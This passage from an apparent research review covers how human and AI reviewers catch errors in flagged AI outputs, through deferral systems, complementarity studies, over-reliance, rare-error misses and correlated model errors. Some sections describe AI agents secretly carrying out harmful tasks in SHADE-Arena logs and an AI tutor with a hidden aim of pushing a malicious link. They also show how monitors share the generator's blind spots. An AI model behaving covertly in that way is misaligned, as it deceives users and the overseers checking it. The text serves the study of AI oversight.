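If case 1 goes to whoever is best at it, Ana reviews case 1, Ben reviews case 2, and together they make 1.55 correct decisions on average. Swapping the cases raises the average to 1.80, but finding that assignment requires considering both cases.

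Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, built a system called DeCCaF that assigns a whole batch at once. It has three parts:

1. A classifier estimates the probability that a case is fraudulent.
2. A second model estimates the probability that a particular analyst will decide a particular case correctly. It learns from past decisions and needs only one analyst's decision per case, so analysts don't have to repeat each other's work.
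3. A solver looks for the assignment with the highest expected number of correct decisions while keeping each analyst within a set workload.

In fraud detection, missing a fraud is much worse than raising a false alarm and turning away an honest customer. Alves and colleagues therefore give missed frauds more weight when they train the first two parts. In their main setting, a false alarm counts 0.057 times as much as a missed fraud, so about 18 false alarms are as bad as one miss.

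They tested DeCCaF on artificial bank-account applications modelled on real ones, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. Nine simulated analysts and the classifier each handled about a tenth of the applications that an alert model flagged as suspicious. The table gives the average loss per 100 flagged applications, where one missed fraud counts as 1.

| Who decides the flagged cases | Alert model wrongly flags 5% of honest applicants | Alert model wrongly flags 15% |
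|---|---|---|
| Nobody (reject them all) | 4.79 | 5.27 |
| The classifier | 4.58 | 4.01 |
| Analysts and classifier at random | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Best available analyst, case by case | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| DeCCaF | 3.40 | 3.19 |

Alves and colleagues also tested false alarms at one fifth and five times the original cost, which gave six scenarios with 25 variations each. They report an average cost reduction of 8.4%. DeCCaF was clearly better than the case-by-case method in five scenarios. In the sixth, which had the lowest false-alarm cost and the stricter alert model, it beat random assignment in only 14 of 25 variations. At that false-alarm cost, the second model ranked the analysts' mistakes worse than chance, so any saving had to come from choosing which cases to leave to the classifier.

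These gains are moderate, and it isn't clear how much of them comes from planning the whole batch, because the case-by-case method also trains a separate model for each analyst, whereas DeCCaF trains one for the whole team. The analysts' errors also followed a formula, and real analysts may be less predictable. Alves and colleagues warn that an analyst who gets the hardest cases will seem to perform worse than those who get the easy ones. They suggest also giving everyone some random cases so that managers can compare analysts fairly.

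### Reviews that lower accuracy

DeCCaF estimates how often each analyst is right, and a policy that leaves this out can do harm. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) gives an example from the Columbia River, where water above 18°C can harm salmon. A fixed classifier predicts from weather and river flow whether each day will be too warm, and an expert can review the prediction. In the paper's main scenario, a missed warm day counts as 100 times as bad as the burden of a review, and a false alarm counts as three times as bad as that burden.

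If reviewers are always right, a prediction of "safe" is worth reviewing when the chance that it is wrong is above 1%, and a prediction of "too warm" only when that chance is above 33%.

The classifier alone was right on 92.7% of 1,208 test days. Yu and colleagues then simulated reviewers of different quality, using a policy that assumed reviewers were perfect and sent them 44% of the days.

| Reviewers | Accuracy of the final decisions |
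|---|---|
| None | 92.7% |
| Right 90% of the time | 91.3% |
| Right 95% of the time | 93.6% |

Review breaks even when reviewers are as accurate as the classifier was on the days sent to them, which was 93.05%. If reviewers are 90% accurate, overall accuracy falls by 0.44 × (93.05% − 90%), or about 1.3 percentage points, which matches the simulation.

The classifier did so well on the days flagged as doubtful because the policy selected days by cost, and many of them were "safe" predictions with only a small chance of error. Accuracy isn't the right goal when costs are this unequal, because a policy can lower accuracy and still save money by preventing a few very expensive misses.

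The review policy cost less when it accounted for reviewer accuracy. When reviewers were right only 70% of the time, a policy that assumed they were always right cost 1.99 per day, where 1 is the cost of a review. A policy that used their true accuracy reviewed fewer days (37%) and cost 1.56. Even that was a poor use of reviewers, because a fully automatic rule, which predicted "too warm" more readily, cost only 0.60. Yu and colleagues show that the operator should rank cases by the expected saving from a review and stop when the saving reaches zero, even if the budget allows more reviews.

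The break-even point is much lower when the discriminator flags outputs that are much more likely than average to be wrong. In the running example, 64% of the flagged outputs are correct, so reviewers who replaced each one with their own answer would need to be right more than 64% of the time to improve accuracy. For outputs picked at random, they would need to be right more than 97% of the time.

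The river study also shows that better error detection can go with higher costs. A model that combined six signals had a higher AUROC for detecting the classifier's errors than confidence alone (0.889 against 0.869). But with perfect reviewers, it cost 0.57 per day, compared with 0.42 for Chow's rule, which uses only confidence. The six-signal model was trained on 1,195 days with about 100 errors, which is very little data for telling a 0.5% risk from a 2% one, and the threshold that mattered was 1%. When Yu and colleagues fixed the number of reviews, one score was best for reviewing 5–10% of days, another for 15–20%, and a third for 30–50%.

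Their simulated reviewers make mistakes at the same rate on every day, which real ones almost certainly don't.

### Fewer thorough checks or more quick ones

Instead of 500 six-minute reviews, the operator could pay for 250 reviews of twelve minutes or 1,000 reviews of three.

Having two people check each output is more thorough, but as Leitão and colleagues point out, assigning *n* analysts to every case divides the team's capacity by *n*. In the running example, one reviewer per output fixes 80% of the 180 errors in the top 500 outputs, or 144. Two reviewers who miss errors independently would fix 96%, but could cover only 250 outputs. To match the 144, those 250 outputs would have to contain 150 of the 180 errors. Two people probably also miss many of the same errors, so a second reviewer looks worthwhile only if the errors are heavily concentrated at the top of the queue.

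*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) measured how much extra effort helps when the reviewer is an AI model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short briefs, each containing nine figures from company filings, and could look up one line of a filing at a time. Lijo planted one wrong figure in each of 25 briefs and varied the number of lookups allowed.

| Lookups allowed | 0 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
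| Planted errors caught | 0% | 32% | 48% | 100% |

The first lookup increased the chance of exposing the error the most, because the model tended to start with a suspicious figure. A random lookup would have exposed the error 15% of the time. Each later lookup added eight or nine percentage points on average. These estimates are rough because there were only 25 briefs.

Suppose the outputs in the running example were briefs like these, and the operator could have reviewers do at most 4,500 lookups. The table shows how many errors reviewers would catch at Lijo's rates.

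| | 500 outputs, nine lookups each | 4,500 outputs, one lookup each |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs chosen by the discriminator | 180 | at most 96 |
| Outputs chosen at random | 15 | about 43 |

Quick checks catch almost three times as many errors as thorough checks without a discriminator, but thorough checks catch nearly twice as many as quick checks with one, because more than half of the errors are in the 500 outputs it ranks highest. The calculation ignores the time a reviewer needs to open and read each output, so it makes quick checks look better than they are.

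The operator doesn't have to give every output the same time. Lijo uses a result from the mathematical theory of search, which the researcher B. O. Koopman developed in the 1940s and 1950s. If the chance of *not* having found an error shrinks by the same proportion with every extra minute, the best checking time is

minutes = k × ln(chance of being wrong ÷ cut-off)

where k is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. Outputs below the cut-off get no check. With k at five minutes and a cut-off of 1%, an output with a 36% chance of being wrong gets 18 minutes, and one with a 3% chance gets five and a half. Every output that gets a check then has the same 1% chance of still containing an error. The operator moves the cut-off until the total fits the available hours. The formula needs calibrated scores, unlike a plain ranking, and it treats errors in all outputs as equally hard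 to find.

Lijo's AI reviewer didn't divide its effort this way when it could choose. The prompt set a lookup at 3 minutes and a missed error at 10 hours, and gave the true share of wrong briefs. In 96% of 120 reviews, the model checked either none or all nine of the figures. It switched from checking none to checking all between error rates of 2% and 5%, close to the 4.5% at which a full check saves as much time as it takes. At 5%, a single lookup would have saved about four minutes per brief compared with either extreme, counting time lost to missed errors.

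The model checked less when it was told that errors were rare. In another test, 30% of the briefs were wrong. When Lijo told the model 30%, it caught every error. When he told it 3%, it made 7.2 fewer lookups per brief and left a wrong figure in 22.5% of the briefs. Adding an instruction to treat such claims as unverified hardly helped. People may react differently, but reviewers of flagged outputs could easily be given the wrong error rate too. In the running example, 3% of all outputs are wrong but 36% of the flagged ones are, and reviewers need the second figure.

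## Whether reviewers correct what they are shown

The running example assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the wrong outputs that reach them. Experiments with fact-checkers, mammogram readers and physicians suggest that this is optimistic. People corrected between about 45% and 67% of an AI's mistakes, depending on the task and on what they saw, and they also overruled some of its correct answers.

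### A division of labour that worked

*Complementarity* means that a person and an AI do better together than either does alone. One of the clearest demonstrations comes from Jain and colleagues, whose raters checked 1,918 AI-written sentences for factual accuracy. The sentences came from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and their majority verdict counted as the truth.

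The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that Google DeepMind had trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, pick out quotations, reason about each claim and give a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded the badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. The rater's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with that verdict.

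The human raters were 475 paid online workers who were not selected for skill at fact-checking. They did not see the AI's verdicts, and each sentence got five or six ratings on average. Over the whole set, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and the human majority 80.6% (the paper's appendix gives 84.7% for the majority in the same experiment).

Jain and colleagues then let the AI decide every sentence where its confidence was above 62%, and let people decide the other 280. On those 280, the human majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. The combined accuracy was 89.3%, significantly better than the AI alone.

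The paper reports percentages rather than counts of errors, but simple arithmetic gives the approximate counts:

| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI's errors | Errors after people decided the doubtful ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% or lower | 280 | 111 | 80 |
| Above 62% | 1,638 | 125 | 125 |
| All | 1,918 | 236 | 205 |

Even in this successful experiment, reviewers saw only 15% of the outputs, which contained 47% of the AI's errors. Flawless reviewers could have raised the combined accuracy to only 93.5%, because they would not have seen the 125 confident errors. The actual raters removed a net 31 errors, or 13% of the total.

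Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which makes the result look slightly better than it should. But other thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone, and a later round of ratings gave 90.3% at the same threshold, so the gain is probably real.

### What reviewers see next to an output

The raters in that experiment worked from scratch. To find out whether the AI's work would help raters, Jain and colleagues ran ten versions of the task, each with a different group of about 72 raters. One group got no help. Eight groups saw parts of the AI rater's work: the search results alone, the search results with selected quotations, or one of six combinations of evidence with reasoning, verdicts and a confidence score. The tenth group saw a "debate", which consisted of one AI-written argument that the sentence was accurate and another that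 it was not.

The table gives the accuracy of individual raters, not majorities, on the 280 doubtful sentences.

| What the raters saw from the AI | Right when the AI was wrong | Right when the AI was right | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.5% | 71.3% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 64.0% | 79.3% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | about 45% | 86% | 69.8% |

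The 45% is an estimate from the other two figures in its row. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts agreed with it more often, which helped when it was right and hurt when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues call the harmful part *over-reliance* and found it whenever raters saw the overall verdict with either the reasoning or the confidence score. When raters saw the verdict alone, the drop was too small to rule out chance.

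This happened even though the display told raters that the AI's work could be misleading and labelled each verdict as possibly incorrect. In a separate test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right, but those who saw the reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on the AI's mistakes than unassisted raters offered the same bonus.

Only the search results with quotations improved overall accuracy by a statistically significant amount. A likely reason is that the quotations came word for word from websites, so they could still be useful when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from them. Raters also had no verdict to copy, so they had to reach their own. Search results alone and the debate both made little difference. The debate had twice as much text as any other version, and many raters may have ignored it.

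These rates can replace the assumed 80% in the running example, where 180 of the 500 flagged outputs are wrong and 320 are correct. A rater fixes an error by getting a sentence right that the AI got wrong, and spoils a correct output by getting a sentence wrong that the AI got right.

| What reviewers see | Errors fixed | Correct outputs spoiled | Errors removed on balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumption | 144 | 0 | 144 |
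| Nothing from the AI | 111 | 92 | 19 |
| Search results and quotations | 115 | 66 | 49 |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 81 | 45 | 36 |

This is too pessimistic for many workplaces, because the rates come from single, untrained raters on sentences that were hard for the AI, and a professional editing a draft usually needs a reason to change it. But the table shows how much the results depend on assuming that reviews do no harm. It also shows that the quotations helped mainly by stopping raters from overruling correct verdicts. They hardly changed the number of errors fixed, so they would do little for an operator who mainly wants to catch a few dangerous outputs.

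#### More raters and more practice

Jain and colleagues got their best result, 91.3%, by combining the search results and quotations with a majority vote. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 doubtful sentences, which left about 43 errors, compared with the AI's 111.

That is a large improvement, but it takes a lot of work. The raters managed about 15 ratings an hour, so five or six ratings for each of 280 sentences take roughly 100 hours, or about an hour and a half for each error removed. Every form of assistance also slowed the raters down.

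The 91.3% is also partly due to practice, because people who had taken part in earlier rounds could join this one. In a later round with experienced raters, individual accuracy without assistance rose from 75.1% to 82.7% over the whole set. The combined system reached 90.3% with unassisted raters and 90.5% with raters who saw the search results and quotations, so the advantage of the assistance had almost disappeared.

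Showing these experienced raters everything, including the verdicts and the confidence score, lowered their individual accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% without assistance to 70.0%. An operator who tests a review screen on new staff should therefore test it again once those staff are experienced.

### A much smaller gain on other tasks

Rishub Jain, one of the two lead researchers on the fact-checking study, also directed a follow-up on a wider range of tasks. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, collected 1,886 questions from nine sources. Some were about facts that anyone could look up, while others required graduate-level science, logic or careful reading of a long story. For three of the sources, the task was to decide whether the AI assistant in a conversation or action log was behaving suspiciously.

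Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini answer every question 20 times and used its most common answer. That answer was right on 98.3% of the questions from one source, so they left that source out of the combined system. They used 40% of the remaining 1,586 questions to set thresholds and tested the system on the other 952. The human answers, up to three per question, came from 420 online workers without expertise in the subjects.

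The AI alone was right on 68.9% of the 952 test questions, and the best combination of people and AI was right on 69.3%, a gain of four questions. The researchers estimated that the study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect this small, so the true gain could easily be zero.

People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions. A system that always chose correctly between them could therefore have reached about 78%, but the actual system achieved only about a twentieth of the possible gain. Xu and colleagues call the 8.9% small, and it does limit what any combination of people and AI can achieve. But finding those questions was the harder problem, since a fifth of them would have been enough to match the 1.6-point gain in the fact-checking study.

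#### Why the two results differ

| | Jain and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone, all cases | 87.7% | 68.9% |
| Human majority, all cases | 80.6% | 49.9% |
| AI on its least confident cases | 60.5% | 37.7% |
| Human majority on those cases | 71.3% | 35.2% |
| Combined, without assistance | 89.3% | 69.3% |

The third and fourth rows explain most of the difference. In both studies, the AI did much worse than usual on the cases it was least sure of. In the fact-checking study, people also found those cases somewhat harder but still did better than the AI. In the follow-up, the questions that were hard for the AI were just as hard for people, so handing them to people gained nothing on average.

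This has a lot to do with the tasks. Anyone with a search engine has a fair chance of checking a factual sentence, but a non-chemist may be unable to answer a question about organic chemistry however long they search. The follow-up's results support this explanation. On FACTS Search, one of its sources, which consists of factual questions that people can research online, the combination raised accuracy from 86.7% to 88.3%, the same 1.6 points as in the fact-checking study. That is only three questions, but the combined system gained only four overall. Experts might have added more on the science questions.

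The quality of the confidence score also matters. Xu and colleagues write that the AI's confidence was distributed similarly over right and wrong answers, which would make it almost useless for choosing what people review. In their appendix, though, they report that confidence had an AUROC of about 0.80 on the general benchmark and about 0.50, no better than chance, on the three deception tasks. Some of the 0.80 probably comes from telling hard sources apart from easy ones. The combined system couldn't use that, because it set a separate threshold for each source or group of sources.

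As in learning to defer, the operator also needs to know where people would do better than the AI. Before relying on reviewers, the operator can compare how people and the AI do on a sample of flagged cases. If people do no better, more reviews of that kind won't help.

#### People and AI noticed different signs of deception

The deception tasks are the closest to what safety researchers want reviewers for. In one set of conversations, an AI tutor had a hidden aim, such as getting the user to click a suspicious link or find somebody's email address. People noticed attempts at social manipulation that the AI reviewer missed, while the AI reviewer noticed technical threats that people missed. Sending each kind of case to whoever handles it better might work well, but the AI reviewer's confidence doesn't help decide who should get which case.

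Another set of logs, from the SHADE-Arena benchmark, showed AI agents doing office tasks such as organising emails or managing accounts. In 71 of the 106 logs, the agent also secretly carried out a harmful task. The AI judged 57.8% of the test logs correctly, and the human majority 42.2%. Calling every log suspicious would have been correct about two-thirds of the time. With both judges this weak, no method of dividing the logs between them by confidence could be expected to produce a dependable check.

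#### Suggestions that people adopt too readily

Xu and colleagues also tried two forms of assistance on the questions with the lowest confidence. In one, people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%.

Most of the improvement came from questions the AI had got right, where human accuracy rose by 17.4 points, rather than from people correcting its mistakes. On questions it had got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be chance, and people still adopted its suggestion 61% of the time. They also tended to favour the first suggestion, even when the second was correct. Across all 952 questions, combined accuracy with this assistance was again 69.3%.

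The other method broke each question into about nine smaller ones. The AI answered those it was confident about, people answered the rest, and the AI assembled a final answer. This helped with factual questions that required several lookups, but the method got all 17 deception cases in this part of the test wrong.

In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get the user to click a malicious link while discussing gardening. The AI preparing the review material turned the conversation into ten questions about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away, but none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. An AI that prepares material for a reviewer can leave out what the reviewer is supposed to judge. This seems more serious than a wrong suggestion, which the reviewer can at least disagree with.

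### People miss more errors when errors are rare

The cases in both studies contained many AI mistakes. In a working system, reviewers may check dozens of correct outputs before they see a wrong one, and this affects how carefully they look.

Psychologists have studied the effect mostly with pictures. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes an experiment in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. This seems to happen because people who rarely find a target stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report one.

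Experts also miss things they rarely see. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this at a hospital in the United States. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists who specialised in breast imaging. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising an inserted case while reading it. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 inserted cancers, or 30%.

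Nine months later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 cases, half of them with cancer, in one session. They missed only 12% of the cancers. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed, and at least one of them found each of the other eight. So most of the missed cancers were visible. False alarms were somewhat more common in the session (27% against 20%), though that difference could be due to chance.

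The two settings also differed because the radiologists knew that the session was an experiment. Evans and colleagues argue that this is unlikely to explain the result, since people should try harder with real patients. The laboratory studies found an effect in the same direction.

A good discriminator should reduce this problem. In the running example, about one in three flagged outputs contains an error, so reviewers should miss fewer of the errors in front of them than they would in a random sample. The recall figure does not include this advantage of filtering.

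The advantage shrinks as the generator improves. Suppose the generator makes 30 errors in 10,000 outputs instead of 300, and the discriminator still flags 60% of them. Reviewers now see 18 wrong outputs among the 500, or about one in 28. If reading text is like searching pictures, they will miss a larger share of those 18 than they did of the 180. The operator might then attribute the whole drop in corrections to the better generator, when part of it comes from reviewers missing a larger share of the errors.

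*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) describes the effect as stubborn and notes that it also affects trained airport security officers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) summarises experiments that tried seven remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only remedy that worked was to mix in short bursts of images in which targets were common and tell people after each of those images whether they had been right. It also increased false alarms. The evidence on pairs is mixed, however, because Kunar cites other experiments in which a second reader did reduce misses.

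An operator could apply both lines of work by planting known errors in the review queue. Evans and colleagues suggest routinely inserting known cases to check radiologists' performance. For an output filter, this would measure the correction rate directly, and bursts of planted errors with feedback might also keep reviewers alert. The planted errors would have to resemble the generator's real mistakes, or the measured rate could be very inaccurate.

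### Errors that the software did not mark

Some review tools choose an output and also point to the part that looks wrong. Radiologists in the United States were widely using similar software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms well before modern AI.

Software helps people find cancers when it marks them correctly. But Kunar reports from earlier experiments that people missed many more cancers when the software marked nothing, or marked the wrong place, than when they worked without it. They seem to have treated the marks as a substitute for their own search. If so, they search an unmarked area less carefully than they would without the software, because it looks as if it has already been checked.

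Experienced mammogram readers also failed to overrule the software in 33% to 48% of the cases where its advice was wrong, according to an earlier study cited in *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020).

These problems may help explain why the software did so little good in practice. *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019) cites a 2015 study of 271 radiologists and more than 300,000 patients, which found no benefit from the marks. The radiologists detected a smaller share of cancers when they used them. That software was much cruder than current AI, so the result is weak evidence of how well newer systems find cancers. The risk to the reader's attention still applies, because a more accurate tool gives people more reason to stop looking for themselves.

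The same could happen with text. If a critic lists three faults in a long report, a reviewer may check those three and skim the rest. The reviewer would then be much less likely to correct an error the critic missed, even though the discriminator had flagged the report.

Kunar tested whether it matters when people see the marks that software puts on possible cancers. In two experiments, people without medical training searched mammograms, a tenth of which contained a cancer that Kunar had added. Of the images with cancer, the software marked the cancer correctly on 60%, marked the wrong place on 20%, and marked nothing on 20%. People missed fewer cancers overall when they had to search each image before the marks appeared than when the marks were there from the start, and false alarms did not increase. When people could choose whether to see the marks, they asked for them only 34% of the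 time.

A review tool could easily copy this by hiding the discriminator's comments until the reviewer has read the output. However, Kunar also cites eye-tracking evidence that people search less of an image on the first pass if they know that marks will follow, so reviewers who know that comments are coming may read the output less carefully.

### Physicians with a failing AI

Looking first didn't help when the AI gave a diagnosis instead of a mark. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026) reports a trial that tested whether physicians would notice an AI getting worse and whether they could protect patients from its mistakes.

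The 48 participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each one as normal or abnormal. Eighteen were final-year medical students, although the paper calls all the participants physicians. They received an AI recommendation for every recording, and the instructions described the AI as 96% accurate in earlier tests. The researchers had set the recommendations by hand. Nine of the first ten were correct, as were six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten.

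Half of the participants saw the recommendation before they listened. The other half had to give their own answer first and could change it after seeing the recommendation. Psychologists call this requirement *cognitive forcing* because it is supposed to make people think for themselves.

Participants were right 81.5% of the time in the first block, less often than the AI they were supervising. By the last block, their accuracy had fallen to 58.3%. Every recommendation in that block was wrong, so they still corrected more than half of the AI's mistakes. But from the second block on, they were less accurate with the AI than the participants who answered first had been before seeing its recommendation.

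Cognitive forcing didn't improve accuracy. In the last block, people who answered before seeing the recommendation gave the right final answer 52.1% of the time, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the recommendation first. People who answered first had often reached the right answer and then changed it. Their ability to classify the sounds hadn't failed, because the accuracy of their first answers did not decline significantly over the four blocks.

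Schlicker and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. Participants' confidence in their own answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI. After reading that the AI was 96% accurate, people who kept disagreeing with it may have concluded that they were the ones making mistakes. This could also explain the contrast with Kunar's result. A mark on an image adds a place to look, so a reader who has already found a cancer elsewhere has no reason to withdraw that finding, but a reader whose diagnosis is contradicted by the AI's has to choose between the two.

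Few participants realised that the AI had become less reliable. After the experiment, six of the 48 mentioned it without prompting, and only 18 said they had noticed a decline when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. In the last block, the sound and picture came from different recordings, which should have been a further warning.

The trial was small, and it simulated an extreme failure, an AI that is always wrong. Each block had only ten recordings, the blocks always came in the same order, and the mismatch between sound and picture may account for some of the errors in the last one. Participants were told nothing about the patient except age group and sex, and they never learned the correct answers. A physician on a ward might notice that patients with a "normal" result kept coming back ill, but would also have less time and more distractions, and a real malfunction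 would probably be subtler.

An output filter puts its reviewers in a similar position. They see one case at a time and may never learn which of their decisions were right, so a gradual decline is hard for them to detect. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers should share the responsibility, because they can monitor results over many patients and notice changes a single physician would miss.

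## Which errors escape, and why their share can grow

A discriminator can catch a smaller share of errors over time even if nobody changes it, because the generator changes and users ask for new things. A filter that caught 60% of errors when the operator installed it may catch far fewer a year later. How much recall falls depends on which kinds of error it was already missing.

The kinds of error that the discriminator is worst at catching make up a larger share of escaped errors than of all errors. Suppose the 300 wrong outputs in the running example fall into two groups. In 200 of them a figure is wrong, and the discriminator catches 80% of these. The other 100 have correct figures but a wrong conclusion, and it catches only 20% of these.

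| | Wrong figures | Wrong conclusions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Flagged | 160 | 20 | 180 |
| Escaped | 40 | 80 | 120 |

The totals are the same as before, but wrong conclusions make up a third of all errors, a ninth of the errors reviewers see, and two-thirds of the errors that escape. Anyone who judged the generator by its corrected mistakes would think wrong conclusions were a minor problem.

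Suppose a new version of the generator gets only 50 figures wrong but still draws 100 wrong conclusions. If the discriminator flags each kind of error at the same rate as before, it flags 60 of the 150 errors. The number of escaped errors falls from 120 to 90, but the escape rate rises from 40% to 60%.

The share of errors that escape probably grows as models improve. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 generators with 15 verifiers and found that weak generators made more surface-level errors than strong ones, such as contradicting themselves, and that verifiers reject these errors easily. Recall measured on an old generator may therefore overstate recall on a better one.

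### Confident errors

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) divides a model's errors into known unknowns, where the model is unsure, and unknown unknowns, where it is confident. In the paper's example of an unknown unknown, an image classifier trained on pictures with no white dogs confidently labels a white dog as a cat. A filter that relies on the classifier's confidence will let this error through.

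Language models make many such errors, and on Wang's financial questions their own estimates of being right missed most of them.

*Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) lists four causes of false answers: wrong knowledge, missing knowledge or weak reasoning, too much randomness, and text that departs from its source. Uncertainty scores can often detect errors from the last three, but errors from wrong knowledge usually come with low uncertainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) describes confident errors on questions that the model can answer correctly, and found that existing remedies did little against them. *HACK* (2025) looks for such errors by rewording questions that a model reliably answers correctly.

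The origin of an error affects which discriminator an operator should choose. If the model can produce the right answer, rephrasing the question may expose the error. If the model has learned something false, the discriminator needs an outside source to check against.

### Errors that the generator and discriminator share

A discriminator that is itself a language model may make the same mistake as the generator. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time. Choosing among the wrong answers at random would have given 13%. On another set of questions, with 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%.

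Suppose a discriminator answers each question itself and flags any output that differs from its own. An error then escapes only if both models give the same wrong answer. Suppose also that the discriminator is wrong on half of the questions that the generator gets wrong. If each question has three wrong answers and the models choose among them at random, 17% of the generator's errors escape. If the models choose the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both miss, 30% escape.

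Kim and colleagues found more agreement between models from the same company or with the same basic architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after the researchers accounted for these links. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, comparing only models from different developers. They corrected for the fact that accurate models agree often anyway:

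similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

In the simplest version of the similarity measure, two models agree on a question if both get it right or both get it wrong. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they would agree on 82% of questions by chance. That leaves 18 percentage points of possible agreement beyond chance. If the models actually agree on 91% of questions, they have 9 of those 18 points, so their similarity is 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probabilities the models give to each option.

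The trend is worrying for oversight, but both studies used multiple-choice questions and models that are now old. Part of the trend may come from mistakes in the answer keys. If the key is wrong, accurate models agree on the right answer, and the researchers count their agreement as a shared error.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge free-text answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges favoured models similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

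The bias is strongest when a model checks itself. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six small models on questions about medical images. Each model judged answers in a fresh session that did not show where the answers came from. On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the model had produced it. A model that accepts 60% of other models' errors would then accept 78% to 93% of its own.

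Even when the models had to answer again without seeing their first attempt, they gave the same error or a compatible one in 79% of cases. Lu and colleagues found that models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and their own model family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

Jin and colleagues had more success with a narrower check. The model compares its answer with a rival answer and identifies the smallest visual difference between them, such as which lung contains a shadow. A fresh session then looks only for that difference, without access to either answer. The check reversed 23.9% of the wrong acceptances and 12.1% of the right ones.

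Those rates are useful where errors are common, and judging by the counts, more than half of the accepted answers in this test were wrong. The rates would be far less useful in the running example, where only 120 of the 9,500 unflagged outputs are wrong. The check would catch about 29 of those errors and wrongly hold about 1,135 correct outputs.

### Outputs that nobody scores

Some errors escape because the operator never sends them to the discriminator. Claude Code, for instance, lets some kinds of action run without classifying them. Measurements of how many errors escape this way are hard to find, but the effect on recall is easy to calculate. If a tenth of the outputs in the running example skip the discriminator and contain a tenth of the errors, the discriminator scores only 270 of the 300 wrong outputs. It catches 60% of those, or 162, so the true recall is 54%, although a test on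 scored outputs alone would still give 60%.

Operators presumably exempt the outputs they consider safest, so the error rate among those outputs should be lower. But with no flags or reviews in that group, operators have no routine way to notice if it isn't.

The discriminator can also fail to score the important part of an output because that part is missing. A medical summary that leaves out a drug allergy may contain no false sentence. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people and models looking for flaws in chains of reasoning both found missing premises harder to spot than contradictions or invented facts. *VeriHarness* (2026), on checking long tasks, warns that a model can catch errors in its own work by focusing on one claim at a time or looking up a source, but shared blind spots can remain if no check covers the claim.

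### Weaker groups and unfamiliar cases

A confidence threshold can help one group of cases much more than another. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this on five datasets in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. In one, the model classified the logical relationship between two sentences. Keeping only the most confident half of its predictions raised accuracy from 65% to 75% on the worst group and from 77% to 95% on the next-worst. The worst group's error rate rose from about 1.5 times the other's to five times.

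The likely cause is a shortcut. Words such as "not" often appear in contradictory sentence pairs, so a model can learn to treat them as a sign of contradiction. It will then be confidently wrong about pairs that contain "not" but don't contradict each other.

The same problem can arise in medicine. Doctors often treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, so a model that learns to look for the tube can miss patients who have the fluid but no tube. Jones and colleagues note that these patients matter most because they may not yet have a diagnosis.

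When a model identified hair colour in photographs of celebrities, a stricter threshold made it less accurate on the worst group. Jones and colleagues explain this by proving that, if a group's scores follow a symmetric, bell-shaped curve, a stricter threshold raises accuracy when the model gets more than half of the group right and lowers it when the model gets less than half right. In the second case, most of the model's most confident answers are also wrong.

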